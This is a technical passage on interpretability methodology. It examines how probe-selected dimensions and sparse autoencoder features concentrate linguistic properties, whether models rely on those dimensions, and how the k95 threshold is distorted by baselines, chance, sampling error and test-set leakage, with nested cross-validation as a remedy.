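Later results for the same layer give accuracy at two points on the curve. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran one autoencoder with 65,000 features on Karvonen and colleagues' tasks and on a newer set of 113. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses the same 113 tasks to test autoencoders trained on whitened vectors, which have equal variance in every direction.

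| Autoencoder | Tasks | k = 1 (%) | k = 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin | 35 | 72.2 | 85.2 |
| Chanin | 113 | 76.3 | 80.0 |
| Whitened vectors | 113 | 76.5 | 81.0 |

Chanin's two rows are for the same features, but going from one feature to five adds 13 points on one set of tasks and less than 4 on the other. The choice of k can also change which autoencoder scores best. Chanin found a correlation of −0.4 between the rankings of four similar autoencoders at k = 1 and k = 10.

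Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled the 113 tasks and plotted longer curves, from 1 to 512 features, for the larger Gemma-2-9B. They measured AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Nearly all the curves rose throughout, most smoothly and a few with a sharp jump. But probes on selected features beat the best ordinary probe on the original vector in only 2.2 percent of tasks.

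Some of the shortfall probably comes from the autoencoder itself. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses synthetic vectors with known true features, linear probes reach an average F1 score of 0.974 on the original vectors and about 0.88 on the best autoencoder's features. The choice of baseline for k95 therefore matters. *AdaptiveK* measures concentration as accuracy with the top k features divided by accuracy with all the autoencoder's features. If the autoencoder has lost information, that ratio is higher than it would be with the original vector as the baseline, and the property looks more concentrated.

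### A small k among tens of thousands of features

The best feature tends to score higher when there are more to choose from, even if none was learned for the property. Suppose a property lies along a single direction of a 768-dimensional space with D = 3.5, and the noise is independent and equal in all directions. If the 768 axes point in random directions relative to the property, the best axis typically gives about 58 percent accuracy. The best of 73,728 random directions gives about 61 percent, which is a small gain.

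Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much learning matters. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features but kept part of each network random. In one version, the features' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the directions could move only slightly from their random starting values, and in a third, the weights that determine when a feature is active stayed random. The partly random autoencoders scored about 0.69 in sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. The original coordinates' score of 0.65 came from the same layer and benchmark, so if the figures are comparable, more than half of the fully trained autoencoders' advantage over those coordinates doesn't depend on fully learned features.

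A large enough set of features can also include one for a very specific pattern. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature and still explain nothing. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. Another feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, apparently by responding to punctuation, as the AI-written texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop.

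Averaging over tokens makes such features even more effective. If a feature is active on *not* and exactly zero on every other word, its average is above zero whenever the sentence contains *not*, however long the sentence is. An original coordinate is not zero on the other words, so they add noise to its average. Negation could therefore have a k95 of 1 among learned features but be spread across the original coordinates of the same model.

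Learned features can also make a property look less concentrated. A wider autoencoder may split one broad feature into several narrow ones. It may also show absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) traces to hierarchies where one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Activating both is redundant, so the sparsity penalty favours a "mammal" feature that stays off for pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might miss an arbitrary 5 percent of them. With balanced classes and no false alarms, it alone gives 97.5 percent accuracy, but the missed words may be scattered over many other features. Karvonen and colleagues count split features with a stopping rule, adding a feature only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.

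The features also depend on the training run. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same GPT-2 vectors from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much removing each one hurt the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They traced this to the first principal component, which different runs rebuild from different sets of features. Penalizing the size of the features' values raised the share of the top 50 that had a match from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. The features that matter most to a probe may be more stable, since this ranking measures each feature's effect on the model's predictions rather than on a probe.

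Accuracy can stay the same even if the learned features change. Over five training runs on whitened vectors, accuracy at k = 1 had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. A frozen encoder's 768 coordinates are the same for everyone who probes it, so if one coordinate is enough for a property, other researchers can test that coordinate on new sentences. To do the same with a learned feature, they need the same autoencoder, because a newly trained one may represent the property with a different feature or several.

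## Whether the model relies on the top-ranked dimensions

If a probe can predict tense from ten dimensions of an embedding, those dimensions encode tense. This doesn't show that the model uses them. The researcher trained the probe to predict tense, but the model may produce its output without that information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes could predict tense from encoders that did not need it for their training task. They trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set contained only past-tense sentences, so distinguishing past from present could not help. A comparison set of the same size mixed the tenses. Probes predicted tense with 82.8 and 82.9 percent accuracy from the two versions of one recurrent encoder.

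Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same encoder on the full data but started from random word vectors, the tense probe scored 61.4 percent instead of 82.5. Nothing in the past-tense training pushed the encoder to separate the tenses or to discard the difference between them.

### Removing dimensions and shifting their values

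To test whether a model uses certain dimensions, you have to change them and see what happens to its output. One way is to remove their information by setting them to zero or to their average. The other is to shift their values toward those of another class. If q_i(z) is the average of dimension i in class z, the shift from class z to class z′ is

new x_i = x_i + α_i (q_i(z′) − q_i(z)),

where α_i sets the size of the step. Removal tests whether the output depends on what these dimensions contain. A shift tests something more specific, which is whether the output changes from one class to the other, for example from *makes* to *made*.

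Both tests can miss a dimension that the model uses if another dimension carries the same information. In the earlier example, two identical dimensions have the value 3 for past and 1 for present. Suppose the model computes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 2 and treats positive scores as past. Setting x₁ to its average of 2 in a past-tense sentence lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, so the output is still "past", although the model uses x₁. Shifting x₁ to 1 lowers the score only to zero. Doubling the shift takes x₁ to −1 and flips the output, but x₁ is never −1 in a real sentence.

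Another option is to remove the property from all dimensions at once. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change to the vectors that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a property. For two classes, this means giving them the same average vector. The size of the change matters because a badly distorted vector can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares BERT vectors before and after removing three linguistic properties. The cosine similarity between the original and changed vectors was 0.89 to 0.95 with LEACE, while an older method lowered it to 0.31 and 0.37 for two of the properties.

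### Zeroing dimensions in translation and language models

In 2018, Dalvi and colleagues zeroed dimensions inside their recurrent translation networks and measured the drop in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference. Zeroing the 50 top-ranked dimensions, about 2.5 percent of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. In language models, zeroing top-ranked dimensions raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, much more than zeroing bottom-ranked ones.

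Dalvi and colleagues made this ranking without a probe, however. They trained three copies of each model on different data and scored each dimension by its highest correlation with any dimension of another copy. They reasoned that separately trained models would all learn whatever the task required. The ranking uses no linguistic labels, so the 15 to 20 points are not evidence about the dimensions a probe would choose.

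They tested probe rankings in their English–French model. Zeroing dimensions in the order given by a part-of-speech or semantic-tag probe harmed translation less than starting at the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than starting at the bottom. The semantic order did slightly more harm than the part-of-speech order. The model therefore depends to some extent on the dimensions these probes rank highly, but random dimensions would have been a stricter comparison than the bottom of the cross-model ranking. A lower BLEU score also doesn't show that the translations contained part-of-speech errors.

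*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) includes both missing checks in a study of neurons that respond differently to two senses of a word, such as *match*. In models with up to 345 million parameters, replacing these neurons' activations with their averages changed the predictions three to five times as much as doing the same to random groups of equal size. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much. In GPT-2, removing the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other sense.

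### Changing the tense or gender of a predicted word

Antverg and Belinkov tested probe rankings with both kinds of intervention. They changed the top-ranked dimensions of a word's vector in layer 2, 7 or 12 of multilingual BERT, ran the remaining layers, and looked at which word the model predicted in that position. They did not mask the original word, so the unaltered model mostly had to reproduce a word already in its input. The tests covered number and tense in English, Spanish and French, and gender in Spanish and French.

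They counted how often the prediction was wrong, and how often it was wrong in the intended way, meaning that it kept the same dictionary form but had a different value of the property. When the target is tense, changing *makes* to *made* counts as a success, but changing it to *make* or *prepared* does not.

In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, did not change the error rate. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as *and*, and later meaningless punctuation. Sometimes zeroing from the bottom of a ranking gave better results than zeroing from the top. For Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing the 50 dimensions with the largest mean differences produced a 1 percent error rate, and none of the errors changed only the gender. Shifting the same 50 dimensions produced a 49 percent error rate, and 37 percent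 of all predictions had the right word with the wrong gender.

The table averages their shifting results over all 24 combinations of language, property and layer. It shows the share of predictions that changed as intended and the number of shifted dimensions at which that share levelled off. XLM-R is another multilingual model, and the last two columns cover separate models for the three languages.

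| Ranking | Multilingual BERT (%) | Dimensions | XLM-R (%) | Dimensions | Single-language models (%) | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 25 | 59 | 20 | 51 | 36 | 33 |
| Probe weights | 21 | 93 | 20 | 79 | 36 | 51 |
| Gaussian greedy selection | 16 | 91 | 9 | 90 | 32 | 53 |

This nearly reverses the order from probing, where the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of dimensions and mean difference usually came third. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same, and that mean difference is better at finding dimensions the model uses.

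The first conclusion is safer than the second, because the intervention favours the mean-difference ranking. Each dimension moves in proportion to the difference between its class averages, and this ranking puts the largest differences first. Its top 50 dimensions therefore tend to move the vector further than any other 50. A suppressor with no mean difference doesn't move at all, even if a probe needs it and the model uses it. Larger movements would also explain why this ranking caused more errors of other kinds, which Antverg and Belinkov attribute to dimensions that encode several properties. Comparing the rankings after shifts of equal total size would show which explanation is right.

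The steps were also very large. The coefficient α_i was 8 for the top-ranked dimension and fell to 0 for the lowest. With a coefficient of 8, a dimension with averages of 3 and 1 would move from 3 to −13. Smaller steps changed fewer predictions in the intended way, so some of the effect may depend on values that ordinary text never produces in the model. But shifting dimensions from the top of a ranking always worked better than shifting random ones, so the rankings find dimensions that can change the output.

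Changing a single learned feature can have a similar effect. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) finds that doing this while a language model translates a sentence is often enough to switch the translation's tense or gender.

### Reconstructing the vector from linguistic features

Shen and colleagues reverse the usual direction of probing. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the model's vector from known features of the input, such as the speaker, the speech sounds, the words and the syntax. Its error is the unexplained variance,

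UV = (squared error of the reconstruction) / (total variance of the vectors).

They then leave out one set of features, refit the regression, and measure how much UV rises. The increase is the part of the vector that only those features explain. Unlike ordinary probe accuracies, this measure puts different properties on the same scale.

A property can be easy to decode and still account for very little of the vector. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a speech model to identify speakers. In its top layers, an ordinary probe could still recognize speech sounds well above the majority baseline. But leaving out the phonetic features hardly raised UV, while leaving out the speaker raised it almost to 1.

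The method also helps separate properties that occur together, such as a word's identity and its part of speech. In BERT, leaving out the syntactic features raised UV even though the regression still had fastText vectors for the words. Leaving out the word vectors raised UV more, but that comparison is less reliable because a larger set of features can explain more. In a speech model, cutting the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57 percent of its original value.

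A small contribution doesn't mean a property is unimportant to the model. In the Gaussian model with 768 dimensions and D = 3.5, a probe is 96 percent accurate, but the difference between the classes accounts for only D²/4 = 3.06 of a total variance of about 771, or 0.4 percent. This figure is the same for the focal and the even property, so UV for the whole vector doesn't show how many dimensions a property occupies. Shen and colleagues note that their method is observational and can't show what the model does with the information.

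### What use means for a sentence embedding

A sentence encoder doesn't predict a word that an intervention could change. Its output is the embedding, and a search system typically compares two embeddings u and v by cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

One reasonable definition is that an encoder uses a dimension to the extent that changing it changes the similarities between embeddings. But a classifier trained on the embeddings could use the dimensions just as a probe does, so whether a dimension is used depends on what is computed from the embeddings.

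Unlike a probe, cosine similarity can't give a large weight to a small but informative dimension. Suppose a sentence and its negation have embeddings of length 1 and a cosine of 0.95. Their squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.10. If the ten best dimensions for a negation probe contribute 0.02 of this, making them identical in the two vectors raises the cosine only to about 0.96. The probe could be nearly perfect using just those ten dimensions, even though they would barely affect a search.

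Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found the opposite mismatch in token vectors from language models. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for 99.6 percent of the average cosine between random tokens. But when they zeroed dimensions and measured how the models' predictions changed, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions. These models were not trained to produce similarities, and in most of the sentence encoders that Takeshita and colleagues tested, removing outlier dimensions had no special effect.

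### Interventions on sentence encoders

No published experiment seems to have altered a linguistic probe's top k dimensions in a similarity-trained sentence encoder and measured the change in similarity, though several studies come close.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) works with individual dimensions. It first shows that recent encoders give negation little weight. When people rated two sentences as almost entirely dissimilar, the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its own negation than to the second sentence in 99 percent of cases on average. Even when people rated the two as nearly equivalent, the negation was closer in almost a quarter of cases.

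Cao then splits the cosine into one term per dimension. For a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation, he calculates how much more each dimension adds to the sentence's similarity to the paraphrase than to its similarity to the negation. Giving more weight to the dimensions with the largest differences significantly improved the encoders' handling of negation. So the embeddings already contained the information, but it had little effect on the ordinary cosine. Cao ranks dimensions using similarities rather than a probe, and he reweights the whole vector instead of altering k dimensions.

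Other studies remove whole directions. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, used LEACE to erase information about each text's language from the embeddings of ten encoders. In searches between German and Italian summaries of Swiss court cases, the erasure raised the share in which E5-large ranked the matching summary first from 17.5 to 82.6 percent. Language therefore strongly influenced similarity, but a difference in language is much larger than a difference in tense or negation.

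Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, come closer to testing reliance on grammar, although their sentence vectors come from inside language models. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, then removed the direction of that average from each sentence's vector. A probe's accuracy at identifying the sequence fell from 85 to 10 percent, but the share of sentences whose paraphrase was among the three nearest by cosine rose from 85 to 90 percent. Finding paraphrases this way therefore didn't require the syntax that the probe had read. On a different measure, which compares the neighbourhoods of whole sets of sentences, removing syntax made paraphrases less similar. Whether the model relies on these directions again depends on which output is measured.

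In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) changed learned features of BGE, a similarity-trained encoder. For a question about the purpose of university, strengthening a feature for employment raised the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three. Such features concern topics, which retrieval training rewards the encoder for capturing.

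The missing experiment would be cheap, because nothing remains to be computed after the embedding except the similarity. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) copies internal values from one run of an encoder into another and measures the share of the change in similarity that this reproduces. The same measure would work for the top k dimensions of a finished embedding:

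impact(k) = (s_k − s₀) / (s_all − s₀).

Here s₀ is the similarity between a sentence and a third text, s_all is the similarity after replacing the sentence with its negation, and s_k is the similarity after copying only the top k coordinates from the negation. The third text must give clearly different values of s_all and s₀. If the vectors' lengths hardly change, 26 random coordinates out of 768 would have an average impact of about 0.03. If the 26 coordinates that a negation probe ranks highest also had an impact near 0.03, similarity would depend on them no more than on randomly chosen ones.

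## What a single 95 percent threshold leaves out

A study of ten properties in three encoders produces 30 accuracy curves, so researchers usually summarize each curve with one number, such as k95. That number depends on how concentrated the property is, but the baseline accuracy, the chance level, the choice of 95 percent and the size of the test set can also change it.

### Dependence on the baseline

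The Gaussian model shows how much the baseline matters. For a property spread evenly over 768 dimensions, with baseline accuracy A, the threshold falls at

k = 768 × ( Φ⁻¹(0.95A) / Φ⁻¹(A) )²,

rounded up, where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy back into a distance on the bell curve. The second column of the table gives the result for different baselines. The third uses a threshold that accounts for chance.

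| Baseline accuracy (%) | k95 | Dimensions for 95 percent of the gain over chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99 | 151 | 213 |
| 97.7 | 413 | 542 |
| 82.0 | 542 | 672 |
| 70.0 | 508 | 687 |
| 60.0 | 373 | 692 |
| 55.0 | 155 | 693 |
| 52.0 | 1 | 694 |

The property is equally dispersed in every row, yet k95 ranges from 1 to 542. It is low at the top of the table because the full vector separates the classes far better than 95 percent accuracy requires, so a fifth of the dimensions is enough, and low at the bottom because the threshold there is close to chance accuracy.

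A single 95 percent threshold can distort comparisons between properties with different baselines. In BERT, Karwa and Singh found a k95 of 11 for tense, with a baseline of 99.75 percent, and 25 for definiteness, with a baseline of 94.5 percent. An evenly spread property would have a k95 of 257 at the first baseline and 485 at the second. The difference in baselines alone could therefore account for much of the difference between 11 and 25.

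### Correcting for chance

With two balanced classes, any baseline below about 52.6 percent puts the threshold under 50 percent, which a probe can reach by guessing. That is why the control sets of unrelated sentences had a k95 of 1. Baselines somewhat above 52.6 percent also make the rule too lenient. To reach the threshold, a probe must recover 90 percent of the gain over chance when the baseline is 100 percent, but only 70 percent when the baseline is 60 percent.

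The remedy is to take 95 percent of the gain instead of 95 percent of the accuracy. If c is the chance level, the threshold becomes

c + 0.95 × (A(all) − c).

For the evenly spread property, the required number of dimensions then stays between 672 and 694 for baselines from 52 to 82 percent. It still drops when the baseline is close to 100 percent, because accuracy can't rise further.

You could remove this last effect by converting accuracies to D² and taking 95 percent of that, which gives 730 dimensions at every baseline. But the conversion assumes Gaussian classes, and near 100 percent a small change in accuracy changes D² a lot. With 400 test sentences, classifying one more correctly can raise accuracy from 99.5 to 99.75 percent, which increases D² by 19 percent.

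Correcting for chance can change whether a published result passes a 95 percent threshold. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) predicted Parkinson's disease from gene activity in blood. They report that 50 gene measurements, with an AUC of 0.811, matched 1,000 measurements, with an AUC of 0.844. The smaller set has 96 percent of the larger set's AUC, so it would pass. But the chance level for AUC is 0.5, and the smaller set has only 90 percent of the larger set's gain over chance, so it would fail after the correction.

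The correction doesn't help when there is almost no gain to recover. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, predicted brain recordings from language models' word vectors and counted how many directions the prediction needed. They measured performance by correlation, which is already zero at chance. When they included curves that peaked barely above zero, the count for some model layers rose by about 1,000, so they excluded any curve whose peak was 0.005 or less. A similar rule for probes would be to report no threshold unless the baseline is at least three standard errors above chance, which is 57.5 percent for 400 test sentences and two balanced classes.

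### Class imbalance and confidence

Chance accuracy is higher when one class is more common. If 65 percent of the examples belong to one class and the baseline is below 68.4 percent, a probe can meet the 95 percent threshold and still be less accurate than always guessing that class. In Latin, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found an accuracy of 65 percent, which was barely better than guessing, and normalized mutual information of roughly zero. They therefore prioritized mutual information in their analysis.

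*On the (In)Significance of Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Datasets* (2025) contains a similar case. The study trained classifiers on small random sets of features and checked whether their accuracy came within 5 percent of that achieved with all features. In one dataset, a single feature gave unusually high accuracy, which the study attributes to severe class imbalance. Balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, avoids this problem because always guessing one class scores only 50 percent when there are two.

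Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the probe is. Suppose two probes are each right on 90 percent of a balanced test set. One always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9, and the other always gives it 0.999. Normalized mutual information is 0.53 for the first and 0.002 for the second, because the second probe's overconfident errors cancel nearly all the information in its correct answers.

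Accuracy and mutual information can reach 95 percent of their baselines at different numbers of dimensions. In the comparison by Stańczak and colleagues, probes retrained on 250 random dimensions had nearly 95 percent of the baseline accuracy but only 86 percent of the baseline mutual information.

### Why 95 percent?

The theory gives no reason to prefer 95 percent. Paris and Finn used 99 percent of the peak. In one 2020 paper, Dalvi and colleagues used 97 percent of the baseline for dimensions and 99 percent for layers. Because accuracy curves flatten near the baseline, a small change in the threshold can greatly change the number of dimensions needed.

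Durrani and colleagues measured this by increasing the accuracy they were willing to lose from 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

| Model | Parts of speech, 0.5 points | Parts of speech, 2 points | Supertagging, 0.5 points | Supertagging, 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 400 | 250 | 1,500 | 698 |
| XLNet | 400 | 250 | 1,500 | 734 |
| Transformer version of ELMo | 430 | 215 | 2,365 | 716 |
| ELMo | 368 | 153 | 1,014 | 675 |

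Under the stricter rule, the transformer version of ELMo needs 58 percent more dimensions for supertagging than BERT or XLNet, which suggests that it spreads syntactic information across more dimensions. But the three models need almost the same number under the looser rule. Supertagging takes more dimensions than part-of-speech tagging in all four models under both rules, so this finding is more reliable.

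Paris and Finn also tested whether their main result depended on the threshold. At every threshold, they needed fewer dimensions when they chose directions for predicting brain activity than when they used principal components, and this advantage grew as the threshold rose.

### Two curves with the same k95

A threshold also doesn't show the shape of the curve below it. The next table shows two properties in the Gaussian model, both with a baseline of 96.0 percent and independent dimensions. The first has one strong dimension, with d² = 7.06, and the remaining separation is spread evenly over the other 767. The second has 40 moderate dimensions, each with d² = 0.183, and the remainder is spread over the other 728.

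| k | One strong dimension (%) | Forty moderate dimensions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 75.1 |
| 20 | 91.0 | 83.1 |
| 40 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| 200 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| 768 | 96.0 | 96.0 |

Both properties have a k95 of 40, although a probe can read the first almost as well from one dimension as from 40. With one dimension, the probe falls 0.4 points short of the 91.2 percent threshold, and it needs 39 more dimensions to reach it. If the threshold were 90 percent of the baseline, the first property would need 1 dimension and the second would need 27.

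### Sampling error and the first crossing

A test set of 400 sentences gives an accuracy near 95 percent a standard error of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) = 0.011,

or about 1.1 percentage points. With 10,000 sentences, the size of Conneau and colleagues' test sets, it would be 0.2 points.

Near 91.2 percent, the standard error with 400 sentences is 1.4 points, and an error of this size matters most where the curve is flat. For the property with one strong dimension, k95 would be 1 if the measured accuracies were all 1.4 points too high relative to the threshold, and about 200 if they were all 1.4 points too low. For the property with 40 moderate dimensions, k95 would range from 36 to about 200. Errors in the baseline also move the threshold, and they can partly cancel errors in the rest of the curve if both are measured on the same test sentences.

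Stopping at the first crossing also biases k95 downward. In Karwa and Singh's procedure, a lucky result on the test sentences can end the search early, and later results below the threshold don't restart it. Suppose the true accuracy stays one standard error below the threshold for ten successive values of k. Each measurement then has a 16 percent chance of crossing by luck. If the errors were independent, at least one of the ten would cross 82 percent of the time. Real errors are correlated because successive probes share test sentences and most of their dimensions, so the actual chance is between 16 and 82 percent.

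You could instead require accuracy to stay above the threshold at every larger k, but then one measurement that is low by chance can make the count too high. Fitting a smooth rising curve to all the points and finding where it crosses the threshold uses more of the data and is less sensitive to any one measurement.

A probe that just meets the rule can fail it on new data. On Durrani and colleagues' blind test set, three of their 16 probes chosen with the 2-point rule lost more than 2 points of accuracy, though they presumably passed on the data used to choose k. One of the three, BERT's part-of-speech probe, lost 2.34 points.

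### Ranking and stopping on test data

If the test sentences influence the ranking, the top dimensions look better than they are. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) show this in *Model validation in machine learning* using random labels, which no classifier can predict on new data. Ranking the features on the whole dataset before splitting it gave 93.3 percent accuracy, while ranking them on only the training data gave 51.7 percent.

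Datta and Miranda Soberanis found a similar effect with real labels, using 22,277 gene measurements for each of 59 people. Ranking the measurements on all 59 people before splitting the data raised the AUC from 0.711 to 0.998. Ranking by variance, which doesn't use the labels, had no such effect.

The error can also change the shape of the curve. *Reproducible evaluation of diffusion MRI features for automatic classification* (2018) used points in brain scans to classify whether people had Alzheimer's disease. Ranking the points with test data made a small part of the scan look the most informative, because balanced accuracy on one type of scan was highest, at 0.77, with the top 1 percent of points. When the ranking used only training data, the best result was 0.71, with all the points included.

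Probing studies usually have more examples and fewer dimensions than these medical studies, so the effect should be smaller. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured several kinds of leakage on up to 2,047 datasets. Selecting features on all the data made almost no difference in most datasets, but it raised AUC by 0.018 on average when there was more than one feature for every ten examples. Karwa and Singh's datasets, with 768 dimensions and 2,000 sentences, are in that range. A 768-dimensional embedding tested on one of Conneau and colleagues' tasks, which have 100,000 training sentences, would be far outside it.

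Roth found a larger effect from choosing among models by their test scores. Picking the best of ten configurations this way raised AUC by 0.040 on average. A researcher who tries several rankings and penalties and publishes the combination with the best test curve makes the same mistake. Using test data to decide when to stop training, which is more like stopping at k95, raised AUC by 0.008.

Dividing by the baseline doesn't cancel these errors. The baseline probe uses every dimension, so selecting dimensions inflates only the accuracy of the smaller probes, and k95 comes out too low.

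### Three-way splits and nested cross-validation

The simplest protection is to split the sentences into three parts. Researchers can rank the dimensions and fit the probe on the training part, choose between rankings, penalties and values of k on the validation part, and measure the accuracy of the final choice once on the test part. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues trained their probe on one part of each treebank, chose dimensions on the second and measured accuracy on the third. Both sentences of a minimal pair should go into the same part.

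A small dataset may not have enough sentences for three useful parts. Nested cross-validation reuses the data while keeping the three roles separate:

1. Divide the sentences into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the other four into five inner folds. Rank dimensions and train probes on four inner folds, test them on the fifth, and rotate until each inner fold has been the test fold.
3. Choose the ranking method, penalty and k with the best average result.
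4. Rank the dimensions again and retrain the probe on all the data outside the outer fold, using those choices, and measure accuracy on the outer fold.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) uses this five-by-five design to avoid the winner's curse, in which the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With 20 combinations of settings, the design takes 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 training runs, which is little work for logistic regression. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites Varma and Simon's 2006 finding that the resulting error estimate is almost unbiased.

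*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) argues that ordinary cross-validation is usually good enough for choosing a classifier, even though its accuracy estimates are too high. It may also be good enough for deciding which of two rankings is better, since both estimates are inflated, but not for k95, which compares an inflated accuracy with a baseline that involved no selection of dimensions.

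The five outer folds may give five different values of k, and their range gives a first indication of how stable k is. The range isn't a confidence interval, because the folds share most of their training data. When Roth calculated the usual 95 percent intervals from the spread of AUC across five folds, the intervals contained the AUC on a large separate sample only 55 percent of the time.

### When k95 is still useful

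Despite these faults, k95 is compact. It reduces Karwa and Singh's 30 curves to 30 numbers in one small table, where a reader can quickly see that factuality needs 4 dimensions in BERT and voice needs 30. It is also easy to interpret for someone who wants to shrink an embedding and can accept a known loss of accuracy. The application then determines the threshold, and the exact shape of the curve below it hardly matters.

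The k95 is most reliable for comparing rankings of the same embedding's dimensions for the same property, with the same probe and test sentences. Both curves then have the same baseline and chance level, so the threshold is the same absolute accuracy for both. If k95 is 10 for one ranking and 60 for another, the first reached that accuracy with fewer dimensions, apart from sampling error. When comparing two properties or two encoders, the threshold is not a similar absolute accuracy unless their baselines are close.

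### A fuller report

A paper can keep k95 and add enough information for readers to judge it. After separating the data as above, the researcher would report:

1. **The full curve**, with accuracy at k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the full vector, and with the baseline and chance level marked.
2. **A random curve**, with the average and spread of accuracy over about 50 random sets of dimensions at each k.
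3. **Several chance-corrected thresholds**, such as the number of dimensions needed for 50, 80, 90 and 95 percent of the gain over chance.
4. **The area under the curve**, which uses every point instead of one crossing.
5. **Intervals for all of these**, from repeating the ranking on resampled training sentences.

For the area, first convert each accuracy to its share of the gain over chance,

g(k) = (A(k) − c) / (A(all) − c),

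then average g(k) along a logarithmic axis from k = 1 to the full vector. On an ordinary axis, the second half of the vector would account for half the area and the first ten dimensions for about 1 percent. The logarithmic axis gives equal weight to each doubling of k. Paris and Finn use a similar area to compare curves that rise too gradually for a threshold to be informative, though they divide by the peak instead of the full-vector result. The area depends on the length of the vector, so encoders of different lengths need a common upper limit for k.

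The table applies these measures to the two properties that share a k95 of 40.

| Measure | One strong dimension | Forty moderate dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy (%) | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| k95 | 40 | 40 |
| Dimensions for 50 percent of the gain | 1 | 9 |
| Dimensions for 80 percent of the gain | 1 | 28 |
| Dimensions for 90 percent of the gain | 60 | 59 |
| Dimensions for 95 percent of the gain | 341 | 341 |
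| Area under the curve | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy with 40 random dimensions (%) | 61.9 | 65.2 |

The lower thresholds and the area under the curve distinguish the two properties. The higher thresholds show that both properties have a long tail of weak dimensions. Random sets of dimensions score about 30 points below the top 40 dimensions for one property and about 26 points below for the other, so neither property is merely encoded redundantly across dimensions.

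These figures come from a formula and have no sampling error, but measured figures need confidence intervals. Calculating them involves drawing a new training set of the same size from the training sentences, with replacement, then ranking the dimensions again, retraining the probes, and measuring their accuracy on a similar resample of the test sentences. The two sentences in a minimal pair should be drawn together. After 200 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results gives an interval for each threshold and for the area. With eleven values of k, this means training 2,200 probes.

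The resampling has to happen after the split, because otherwise copies of the same example can end up in both the training and test folds. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a system that looks for features chosen consistently across resamples, therefore draws its resamples inside each outer training set. Roth instead resampled whole datasets and then ran cross-validation on them. For decision trees, the resulting 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 22.4 percent of the time, probably because of this overlap between folds.
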